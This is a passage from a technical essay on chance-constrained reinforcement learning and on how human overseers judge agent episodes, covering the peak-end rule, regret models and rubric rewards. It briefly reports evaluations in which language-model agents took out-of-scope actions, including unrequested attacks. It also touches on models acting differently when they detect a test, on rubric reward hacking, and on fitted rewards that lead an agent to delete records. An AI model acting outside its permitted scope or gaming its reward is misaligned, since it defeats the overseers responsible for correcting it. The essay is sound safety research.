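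A constraint takes episode-failing violations out of the reward and caps how often they may happen. If the reward instead subtracts a penalty for each violation, an agent that loses 10 points for a deletion will still delete something to earn 12 extra points. A larger penalty helps only until more reward is at stake. Supporters of constraints argue that an agent shouldn't be able to gain reward by committing a violation serious enough to fail the whole episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, add that mixing safety into the reward requires time-consuming tuning for every new problem.

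### Capping the average or capping the failure rate

Let cₜ be 1 if step t is a violation and 0 otherwise, and let C be the number of violations in the episode. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman, limits the average number of violations. The agent maximizes its average return subject to

E[C] ≤ d.

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that contain any violation:

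P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ.

Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. The two limits can disagree about the same policies.

| Policy | Average violations per episode | Episodes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in 10% of episodes | 0.1 | 10% |
| Ten violations in 1% of episodes | 0.1 | 1% |

A cap of 0.1 on the average allows both policies, while a chance constraint with δ = 5% allows only the one that fails 1% of the time. If the cap on the average is 1, the agent may commit a violation in every episode. Chen and colleagues therefore consider such caps unsuitable for many safety-critical tasks, such as driving, where a single collision is unacceptable.

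An average is the right measure when harm adds up. If every deleted record takes an hour to restore, ten deletions in one session take as long to undo as one deletion in each of ten sessions. But an overseer with a veto fails a session whether it has one deletion or ten.

The two measures also differ in tests of language-model agents. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 runs of its cyber evaluations and found 19 cases of an agent acting outside the scope of the test. That is an average of 0.16 cases per run, but all 19 occurred in 10 runs, so 8.2% of runs contained a violation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two occurred in one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

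In a separate evaluation, AISI tested models in a simulation and reported the share of runs that ended in a particular kind of unrequested, out-of-scope action. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. A 5% cap on the failure rate per run would have ruled out Astra and Sol. But AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such actions, and a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models would fail in ordinary use.

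### The union bound and its cost

The probability of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps:

P(C ≥ 1) ≤ P(c₁ = 1) + … + P(c_H = 1) = E[C].

The probability that an episode contains at least one violation is no greater than the expected number of violations per episode, since an episode with three violations counts once toward the probability and three times toward the expected number. This inequality is known as the union bound or Boole's inequality. To keep the probability at or below δ, it is therefore enough to cap the expected number at d = δ, which any method for ordinary constrained decision processes can do.

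For an episode with 100 steps, capping the probability of a violation at 0.05% per step guarantees that at most 5% of episodes fail. The true rate depends on how the violations are distributed across episodes. If the steps are independent, the failure rate is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.88%, which is close to the bound. If the violations always occur in the same episodes, those episodes contain 100 violations each and make up only 0.05% of the total, a hundredth of the 5% limit.

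Extra safety can reduce reward a lot. Suppose a cautious policy earns 6 points and never fails, while a bold one earns 10 points but commits ten violations in 20% of its episodes. With a 5% cap on failures, the agent can use the bold policy in a quarter of its episodes and earn an average of 7. If the agent instead keeps the union bound at or below 5%, it can use the bold policy in only 2.5% of episodes, because that policy averages two violations per episode. The average return is then 6.1, and only 0.5% of episodes fail.

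Chen and colleagues limit how much an agent can lose this way. A failed 100-step episode has between 1 and 100 violations, so a policy that fails 5% of the time averages between 0.05 and 5 violations per episode. The union bound caps this average at 0.05. The best policy under the true chance constraint can't do better than the best policy with a cap of 5, so the loss is at most the value of raising the cap from 0.05 to 5. In the example, the bold policy gains 4 points for two violations, or 2 points each, so the limit is 4.95 × 2 = 9.9 points. The actual loss was 0.9. The limit is zero when δ = 0, because both constraints then forbid all violations.

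According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ono and colleagues used a conservative additive approximation of this kind in 2015. Experiments in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) confirmed that constraining the bound can produce policies much safer than required.

Adjusting the safety margin by testing can recover some of the lost reward. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) tightens the limits given to the controller. For example, a tank's limit might be set at 95 degrees when the real limit is 100. The method then searches for the smallest margins, called backoffs, that still keep the probability of any violation within a cap. The designer chooses both the cap and the statistical confidence with which the policy must meet it.

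### A flag for the first violation

An exact method needs one extra bit of memory, a flag b that starts at 0, changes to 1 at the first violation and stays there. This is a reward machine with two states, and an episode fails exactly when it ends with b = 1.

Let xₜ(s,b,a) be the probability that at step t the agent is in state s, the flag has value b and the agent takes action a. These probabilities are the occupancy of the enlarged process, step by step. If c(s,a) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

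P(C ≥ 1) = Σₜ Σ xₜ(s,0,a) c(s,a),

where the inner sum is over states and actions. Only violations with the flag at 0 count, so an episode with ten violations adds the same amount as an episode with one.

The failure probability is now a weighted sum of occupancies, as the average return is. The best policy is therefore the solution of a linear program, for which there are fast standard methods:

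- The unknowns are the occupancies xₜ(s,b,a), none of which may be negative.
- The objective is to maximize the sum of xₜ(s,b,a) r(s,a).
- The occupancies at the first step must match the starting probabilities, and the total for each later pair (s′,b′) must equal the probability of reaching it from the step before.
- The failure probability must be at most δ.

For 20-step ledger sessions with 100 screens and five actions, the program has 20,000 unknowns, 4,000 equations and one cap. The agent chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the occupancy for the current screen, flag and step.

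The cap may require the agent to randomize. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution in which the agent randomizes in at most one combination of screen, flag and step, and takes a fixed action in every other. In the earlier example, the agent randomizes once, when it chooses between the cautious and the bold policy.

The same problem can be solved with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is a price for failing the episode. For a fixed λ, the planner maximizes the average return minus λ times the failure probability. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

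Vₜ(s,1) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′,1)]

and

Vₜ(s,0) = maxₐ [r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′,c(s,a))].

The agent receives a penalty of λ for its first violation and no penalty for later ones. After each round of planning, the program raises λ if the policy fails more often than the cap allows and lowers it if the policy fails less often.

In the example, the bold policy is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the cautious one is worth 6, so the bold policy is better when λ is below 20 and the cautious one when λ is above 20. No fixed penalty makes the agent prefer to use the bold policy in exactly a quarter of episodes. At λ = 20 the agent is indifferent between the two policies, and the cap determines how often it uses each. A designer therefore can't always replace a chance constraint with a carefully chosen penalty.

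*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the flag this way, but starts it at 1 and drops it to 0 at the first violation. The paper shows that, for each value of λ, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the enlarged state. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid and Fochesato (2023) developed an exact dynamic-programming recursion for problems with continuous states and actions, where earlier methods relied on conservative approximations.

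Large problems need a different kind of planner, because the flag doubles a state count that may already be enormous. Risk in one branch of the plan also limits how much risk the agent may take in the others. In *Vulcan* (2018), Ayton and Williams avoid this coupling by giving each history its own constraint, chosen to guarantee that the whole policy satisfies the cap. Their program samples possible futures instead of listing every state. It ran tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming and lost a few percent of the best return on average. It also solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes.

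### What the agent does with its allowance

A chance constraint limits how often the agent commits a violation to gain reward, but doesn't stop it from doing so. If deleting a record always saves time, the best policy under a 5% cap may deliberately delete one in 5% of sessions, even if the designer chose 5% to allow for accidents. Only δ = 0 rules out these deliberate violations.

The flag can also make an agent reckless after an accident, because further deletions don't change the failure probability once the session has failed. Schmid and Fochesato warn that optimal policies under joint chance constraints can be "controversial" for many applications.

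*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) identifies a related incentive to fail on purpose. In its small example, one action has zero cost but is always unsafe, while the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. Suppose the designer requires a 25% chance of safety. An agent that always takes the second action exceeds this requirement, so it can halve its average cost by taking the unsafe action in half its episodes and still meet the requirement. The paper proposes optimising over safe trajectories only. In the example, every safe trajectory has a cost of 1, so deliberate failure no longer lowers the cost. The new problem can be rewritten as an ordinary constrained decision process and solved by dynamic programming.

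A designer who cares about damage after the first violation can also limit the average number of violations. When the state includes the flag, both limits are linear in the occupancy, so the second limit adds only one inequality to the linear program.

### Learning a policy under a cap

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can use policy gradients. Let G be 1 for an episode with no violations and 0 otherwise. The average of G is the probability that an episode has no violations, which is the pass rate under a veto. The policy-gradient formula for verdicts therefore applies, with G as the verdict.

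In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chen, Subramanian and Paternain gave what they believed were the first explicit gradients for probabilistic constraints, and used them to train an agent on a continuous navigation problem.

Without a baseline, a failed episode adds nothing to the gradient estimate, because G is 0. If an untrained agent completes only 1% of its episodes without a violation, it learns nothing about safety from the other 99%. The 2023 paper addresses this with a critic instead of a baseline. For each action, it replaces G with the estimated chance that the rest of the episode will be free of violations, or with 0 if a violation has already occurred. If the first violation comes at step 80, the earlier actions still contribute to the update. Chen and colleagues prove that these multipliers vary less than G does. They acknowledge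 that the proof leaves out the gradient's other factor, ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ), so it doesn't establish that the whole estimate is less noisy.

Their learning algorithm, Safe Primal-Dual, adjusts the price of failure during training:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy.
2. It moves the policy parameters in the direction of the return gradient plus λ times the gradient of the chance of a clean episode.
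3. It replaces λ with λ − η(G − (1−δ)), or with 0 if that would be negative, where η is a step size.

With δ = 5%, λ falls by 0.05η after a clean episode and rises by 0.95η after a failed one, so it stays level on average when one episode in 20 fails.

In the long run, the algorithm's policies meet the cap on average, but individual policies may break it. Their average return is at most η(1−δ)²/2 + ε below the best possible, where ε is the error in finding the best policy for each λ. In the earlier example, the algorithm could alternate between the two policies and use the bold one a quarter of the time. If the designer stopped training when the bold policy was the latest and kept only that one, 20% of its episodes would fail. The guarantee also assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy before each change of λ. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues updated the policy only once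 before each change.

For some tasks, even a small failure rate is too high. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of safety may not be enough. They want the agent to stay within a safety budget with probability 1. The state includes the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ,aₜ))/γ,

where l is the safety cost of the latest step and γ is a discount factor. If γ were 1, z would simply be the unspent budget. When z is negative, the agent's task cost becomes infinite. Under a veto, the budget is zero, so the first violation makes z negative, and the sign of z does the work of the failure flag.

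An infinite cost is awkward for a learning program, so Sootla and colleagues replace it with a large number n. They prove that the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process on the enlarged state, and that its optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows. For any finite n, however, the agent can still exceed the budget if the gain is large enough. Requiring safety with probability 1 also causes a problem if every policy has some chance of a violation. Every policy then has an infinite average cost, so the objective doesn't distinguish careful policies from careless ones, as a chance constraint can.

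The change affects only the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning method. Sootla and colleagues tested it with five methods and found that it could outperform the leading alternatives when satisfying the constraint was especially important. They also found that a policy trained with one budget could work with others, since the budget is part of what the agent observes. A later paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), addresses violations during training, which a guarantee for the final policy doesn't cover. It argues that changing the initial budget as training proceeds can reduce these violations, and presents two algorithms that adjust it automatically.

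*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) combines budgets with probabilities by requiring the discounted total of the safety costs to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. A problem may have several such constraints, each with its own budget and maximum failure rate. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, and its policy may depend on information about the trajectory so far as well as the current state.

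### When the overseer says only that the episode failed

The original gradient and the update of λ need only the overseer's verdict on the whole episode. But the flag, the safety budget and the critic need something to detect each violation when it happens. If the overseer reports only that the episode failed, the learner has to work out which step was responsible.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that each combination of state and action is either safe or unsafe. The overseer watches an episode and labels it unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The overseer can also label shorter segments by the same rule, which gives more precise information but takes more work. If q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of the probability that a step is safe, the estimate for a whole segment is the product

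q(s₁,a₁) · q(s₂,a₂) · … · q(s_k,a_k).

Fitting this product directly is difficult when segments are long. If the network starts with an estimate of 0.9 for every step, the product for 1,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step approaches the fraction of that step's appearances that are in safe segments. The program counts the step as a violation if this fraction is below one half. This method resembles uniform redistribution, except that the program turns the result into a yes-or-no label.

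If the overseer makes no mistakes, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the program always labels it a violation. The program's only errors are labeling safe steps as violations. Suppose every ledger session begins with the agent opening the ledger, and 60% of the stored sessions contain a deletion. Opening the ledger then appears in safe sessions only 40% of the time, so the program labels it a violation. If only 30% of the sessions contained a deletion, the program would label opening the ledger as safe.

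Because the program can only overestimate violations, Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the cost limit according to the learned labels also stays within the true limit. A failure flag based on those labels might likewise change to 1 too early but never too late. The proof requires correct verdicts and data on every combination of state and action. Overestimating violations may also lead the agent to avoid useful actions, such as opening the ledger.

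Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated control tasks, with six runs each. In seven of the tasks, the only feedback was one label per episode. They trained the policy with the learned violations and a Lagrange multiplier, and compared it with the best run of a similar method that had access to the true violations. The table shows three of the seven tasks with one label per episode.

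| Task | Return, learned violations | Return, known violations | Unsafe steps, learned | Unsafe steps, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Walker2d | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |

The method learned a lot about individual steps from the episode labels. But the last two columns give the share of steps that were unsafe, not the share of episodes that failed. With 1,000-step episodes, a rate of 0.05% means an average of half a violation per episode. Half of all episodes would fail if each failed episode had only one violation, but only 0.05% would fail if every step of a failed episode were a violation. The experiments therefore don't show whether the agent would satisfy a chance constraint.

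The other four tasks had small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly, and the overseer had to label every step in them. Chirra and colleagues did the same in a driving simulator, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have failed, and a learner can't find the cause of failure without seeing some successes.

To save labels, the program shows the overseer only episodes with enough new states. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and produced better results than other ways of choosing episodes with a limit of 2,000. What the program learned could also transfer to a different body. The Doggo agent, trained on violations learned from a simpler agent, earned 2.00 on the Circle task, compared with 2.69 when trained with the true violations, and took fewer unsafe steps.

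In all these experiments, a script with access to the true violations supplied the labels. Chirra and colleagues note that human feedback is often noisy and suggest testing the method with people. Mistakes by the overseer could undermine the safety proof. If the overseer misses 60% of deletions and the sessions contain no other violations, 60% of deletions appear in sessions labelled safe, and the program classifies deleting records as safe.

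## Whether overseers judge an episode by adding up its steps

Chirra and colleagues assume that an overseer fails an episode for a single unsafe step, however good the rest is. An additive fit instead lets good steps make up for a bad one. Experiments can test which assumption better describes how people judge. If most real verdicts are close to sums, designers can fit step rewards without using reward machines or special planners.

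### The worst moment and the last one

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known evidence against adding. In the short trial, 32 students held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found painful, but less so. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one. Someone who added up the discomfort would always pick the short one, because the long trial has just as much discomfort in the first minute and more after it. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 people picked the long trial.

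Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, which holds that people rate an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. Its length matters little, which psychologists call duration neglect. On a scale from 0 to 14, the students' discomfort averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 in the last part of the long one. If the 60-second reading was the worst, the rule gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The rule also explains the exceptions, since 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

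Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) meta-analyzed such studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the peak-end effect is large and holds across the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of an episode's duration, beginning or trend.

Only part of this pattern conflicts with an additive verdict. The last step can have a larger reward than the others, so a sum can give extra weight to the ending. In the cold-water experiment, the worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, so a sum that counted mainly the last few seconds would predict the choice participants made.

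The peak is harder to fit into a sum. Suppose discomfort is 4 at the last moment of an episode and either 2 or 8 at each of two earlier moments. The peak-end average is 6 if at least one earlier moment is at 8, and 4 if both are at 2. It fails the exchange test because 6+4 does not equal 6+6. The lenient overseer's verdict fails in the same way, because the second check adds nothing after the first.

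Duration neglect conflicts with a sum only when episodes differ in length, because if every episode has H steps, the average is the sum divided by H. If lengths vary, adding a mildly bad step to a very bad episode can improve the average while making the total worse.

The evidence is weaker for less intense experiences. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that, for people who had completed a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort and discomfort they remembered, while the total did not. For whole days, though, people seem to judge by something close to a sum. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three national samples, where the average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how people rated the day. They largely ignored how the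 day ended. The same paper describes evidence that the peak-end pattern weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, when people rely more on what they know about that kind of event than on details they remember.

### Judging someone else's episode

An overseer judges what an agent did, so evidence about how people remember their own pain may not apply. Kahneman and colleagues describe two studies of people who judged someone else's experience. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman (1992), participants read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. An equally weighted combination of the highest and last ratings explained 94% of the variance in their overall judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3%. Participants judged the series 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second adds five minutes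 of discomfort to the first.

The other study followed patients through colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The doctor and nurse rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Their judgments also depended mainly on the worst and last moments and were unrelated to how long the procedure took.

These results show that the pattern isn't limited to people's memories of their own pain. But the observers were estimating how bad an experience felt, and many overseers judge instead whether an agent did a job properly. A passenger rating a drive may well follow the peak-end rule, but an accountant reviewing a ledger session can compare the finished ledger with the invoices, and so has less reason to rely on an impression of how the session went.

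### Summed reward and regret

Designers who train agents on human preferences often show a person two short parts of an episode, called segments, and ask which is better. They usually assume that the person is more likely to prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards, and that the probability of this is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that the usual model, which adds up the rewards for each step in a segment, ignores where the segment starts and ends. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal five moves away. It loses 2 points whether it makes two moves towards the goal or two moves away from it, so the model predicts that people are indifferent between the two segments. Most people would presumably prefer the moves towards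 the goal.

Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the segment with less regret. Here, regret measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)],

where V* is the best expected return from a state and Q* is the best expected return after taking a particular action there. The two moves towards the goal have no regret. Each move away has a regret of 2, because it wastes a move and adds another to the distance, so the total is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the moves towards the goal about 98% of the time. It also ignores luck. An agent that buys a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

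Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better than summed reward did. The regret model also led to policies that better matched what people wanted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learning algorithm models them as adding up rewards. The algorithm then learns optimal advantages, Q* − V*, for each step and wrongly treats them as rewards.

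This work is sometimes relevant to the choice of reward, but it is not evidence against adding, because the experiment tested which quantity people add up, not whether they add. Regret is itself a sum over steps, and each term depends only on the current state and action. The regret model makes the same predictions as summed reward when comparing complete episodes that start from the same state in a deterministic environment.

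Later experiments suggest that the answer also depends on how people are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's stated preferences follow a chosen model without changing what they wanted. The models were based on summed reward, regret, and the change in expected return, which is also a sum over steps. One experiment showed people the calculated regret or summed reward of each segment, and another trained them to follow one of the models. Both interventions brought preferences close to the chosen model, but the training didn't carry over to a new domain, possibly because people were tired. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, though the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

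Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention the Preference Transformer, which Kim and others proposed in 2023. It replaces the usual sum with a weighted sum of non-Markovian rewards to explain preferences, so each step's reward may depend on earlier steps. Since the last reward can depend on everything in the segment, the model can represent any score of a segment. A good fit would therefore not by itself show that people combine steps in any particular way.

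### Adding criteria is different from adding steps

Developers often give a language model's judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula. The judge decides whether each criterion k holds (gₖ = 1) or not (gₖ = 0). Desirable properties have positive weights wₖ and undesirable ones have negative weights, and the reward is

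R = [Σ wₖ gₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) over negative weights] / Σ |wₖ|.

A rubric score is a sum over criteria, but it need not be a sum over steps. A rubric can include the item "The agent checked exactly one payment", which still depends on how the two steps combine when its score is added to the others. A judge can also decide each item from a single step but fail the session if any item is unsatisfactory, in which case the verdict is a veto rather than a sum over steps or criteria.

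A moderate negative weight also can't act as a veto in this formula. Suppose the desirable items have a total weight of 10, and "deletes a record" has a weight of −5. If the agent does everything right but deletes a record, the session scores 10/15, or 0.67. If the agent does nothing, the session scores 5/15, or 0.33, for avoiding the deletion. To rank every session with a deletion below every session without one, the designer would have to give deletion more weight than all the other items combined.

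In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adding up scores on separate criteria with judging all the criteria together. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a program added up the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. In the other, the judge saw all the criteria and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

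| Model that wrote the training criteria | Trained on weighted sums | Trained on single ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| o3-mini | 25.6% | 31.1% |

Single ratings gave better results in both cases. The criteria may interact, so that a good explanation counts for little if the recommended dose is wrong. Or the fixed weights may have been poor, and the judge may have chosen better ones for each question. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures how well the trained models did, not how closely either score matched an expert's opinion of the same answer.

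Having criteria seems to matter more than how the judge combines them. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, a model scored 23.9% when trained on single ratings without a rubric, 34.8% when trained with the physicians' criteria, and 35.9% when trained with criteria that a language model had derived from reference answers. A holistic rating may therefore be most useful when the judge is first given criteria.

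### Judging whole agent trajectories

The medical answers had no separate steps such as tool calls. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which language-model agents use tools, and tests whether automatic judges pick the better trajectory in each pair. AgentRewardBench (2025), a related benchmark, tests automatic judges on web agents' trajectories.

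The scoring rules in the 2026 benchmark are mostly holistic. They rate each trajectory from 1 to 5, and several depend on how steps combine.

| Rule | How it combines steps |
|---|---|
| The worst safety outcome determines the score | A minimum over the episode |
| Any invented tool result gives a score of 1 | A veto |
| Repeating a successful tool call loses marks unless the user asked for an update | Needs a memory of earlier calls |
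| Refusing a harmful request after already making progress on it gives a score of 2 | Depends on the order of steps |

Two people independently applied these rules to 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each person chose both sides equally often, they agreed on about 86% of the planning pairs and 93% of the refusal pairs. People can therefore apply holistic rules fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that they would judge this way without written instructions.

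The automatic judges were much less accurate. The best picked the right trajectory 70% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. On safety, GPT-5 scored 84.8%, while another language model scored 40.7%. Accuracy fell sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance. Newer models may do better, but a judge that loses track of a long episode can't reliably apply a rule about the whole episode.

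Some of the judges' mistakes look like the result of adding up credit for each step. They tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary tool calls, as though each call earned a point. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call without changing anything. In long sessions, they often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end if many helpful turns came before it.

The last mistake may have a different cause, though. When two trajectories have the same helpful turns and differ only at the end, those turns add the same amount to both totals, so a judge who added up the steps would still prefer the trajectory without the violation. Wang and colleagues' example of a safety case has a shared opening of this kind. In such cases, the judge seems more likely to be paying too little attention to the last turn or averaging over the session. The analysis of these mistakes is also qualitative,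 so it doesn't show how common each one is.

### Bias or a real interaction

Supporters of additive rewards can accept this evidence and reply that the departures from a sum are mistakes. An agent shouldn't learn to end a painful procedure slowly just because people remember it more favourably. Kahneman and colleagues themselves call choosing the long trial a mistake. They doubt that the students would have preferred the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Most of the students also said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall.

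However, fitting a sum of per-step rewards to biased verdicts doesn't reliably remove the bias. If overseers give too much weight to the ending, a model that takes the step number as an input will learn a larger reward for the last step and reproduce the mistake. And if an overseer has good reason to fail any session with a deletion, the same model will let enough good work offset the deletion. A designer therefore has to know which departures from a sum are mistakes before deciding whether to remove them.

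Agreement between overseers doesn't settle this, because people can share a bias. In the colonoscopy study, patients, doctors and nurses all neglected duration.

Changing the question overseers answer is more informative than training them to follow a rule. In research on well-being, Mitja Back and his co-authors (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific. If an overseer's verdict departs from the sum of the steps, but the departure disappears when the question is more specific, it probably came from how the overseer formed an overall impression. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could train people to follow either of two competing models, so the fact that people can learn to add doesn't mean that adding reflects what they want.

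A designer can also run the exchange test on real verdicts by showing overseers episodes that differ only in two steps. When the verdicts are noisy, the test can fail even if overseers add up the steps. Suppose the latent score is −1 with no checks, each of two checks adds 2, and a logistic curve converts the score into a pass rate. The pass rates are then 27% with no checks, 73% with one and 95% with both. The exchange test compares 95 + 27 with 73 + 73, so it fails, but only because the logistic curve is not a straight line, since the latent score is an exact sum.

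A reversal is much stronger evidence, because no increasing function of a sum can produce one. For the economical overseer with pass rates of 88% and 12%, a second check lowers the pass rate by 76 percentage points if the agent checked the first payment, and raises it by 76 points if it didn't. With 50 independent verdicts on each of the four possible sessions, the standard error of each difference is at most 10 points, so the reversal would be easy to see. The experiments on regret compared only models that were sums, so none of those models could have explained a reversal.

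Even a clear reversal could reflect a bias, so the designer should also ask about the choice at the point where the agent makes it. The designer would tell the overseer that the agent has checked the first payment and ask whether it should check the second, then ask the same question about an agent that skipped the first. An economical overseer would say no and then yes, and would presumably stand by both answers after seeing them side by side. If Kahneman and colleagues are right about the towel, the students who chose the long trial would change their minds if asked this way.

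## How an additive fit can choose the wrong behaviour

Even if overseers don't judge episodes by adding up steps, a sum of step rewards that gets some verdicts wrong may still lead the agent to the right behaviour. Supporters of additive fits rely on this, but whether it happens depends on what the fit fails to capture, which depends on the overseer's rule and the episodes in the data.

### The closest sum

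A least-squares fit is a projection. The verdicts on the four possible ledger sessions are four numbers, or one point in a four-dimensional space. The points that are sums of step rewards form a flat, three-dimensional part of that space, and the fit gives the one closest to the verdicts. The fit weights each session by how often it occurs in the data, so the closest point can differ between datasets even when the overseer is the same.

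If the data contain every combination of actions equally often, the closest sum for a trajectory τ is

ȳ + Σₜ (ȳ(aₜ) − ȳ),

where ȳ is the average verdict and ȳ(aₜ) is the average over episodes in which the agent takes action aₜ at step t. The fit keeps the average effect of each action and discards the interactions between steps.

With two steps, the error depends directly on the exchange test. Let D be the sum of the verdicts on "check, check" and "skip, skip" minus the sum of the verdicts on the two mixed sessions. The fit is then too low by D/4 on the first two sessions and too high by D/4 on the mixed ones. These are its predictions for the three overseers:

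| Pass if the agent checks | D | check, check | check, skip | skip, check | skip, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both payments | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| exactly one | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| at least one | −1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first row is the strict overseer's earlier fit, which does no harm. For the economical overseer, who wants exactly one check, the fit gives every session the same score, so the learner learns nothing about which sessions pass, even after seeing a verdict on every possible session.

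The same overseer's verdicts can give a check a positive or a negative fitted value, depending on the data. Suppose the agent checks the second payment with probability q, whether or not it checked the first. For the economical overseer, the fitted value of checking the first payment is then 1 − 2q. This is +0.8 if the agent rarely checks the second payment (q = 0.1) and −0.8 if it usually does (q = 0.9).

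### Two cases where the fit picks the wrong action

The lenient overseer wants at least one check, and the fit ranks every passing session above the failing one. It can still favour the wrong behaviour when checks take time. Suppose we subtract 0.2 for each check. One check is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and two are worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent should make only one. But the fit scores one check at 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 and two at 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85, so the agent makes both.

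Changing the penalty per check doesn't help. The fit assigns each check a value of 0.5, so two checks score highest if the penalty is below 0.5, and no checks score highest if it is above 0.5. One check is the best choice for any penalty between 0 and 1, but under the fit it never scores higher than both alternatives, because an additive fit assigns the second check the same value whether or not the agent made the first.

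The error is more serious under the rule "at least one check and no deletion". Suppose the data contain sessions with two optional checks and an optional deletion, with all eight combinations equally common. The best additive fit is

0.5 + 0.25 for each check − 0.75 for a deletion.

The fit separates passes from failures in those eight sessions, scoring every passing session at least 0.75 and every failing one at most 0.5. But when sessions can be longer, a session with a deletion and five checks scores 1.00, while a clean session with one check scores 0.75. The overseer fails the first and passes the second. If deleting a record saves enough time for four extra checks, an agent that maximizes the fitted score will delete it.

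### Refitting after the agent changes

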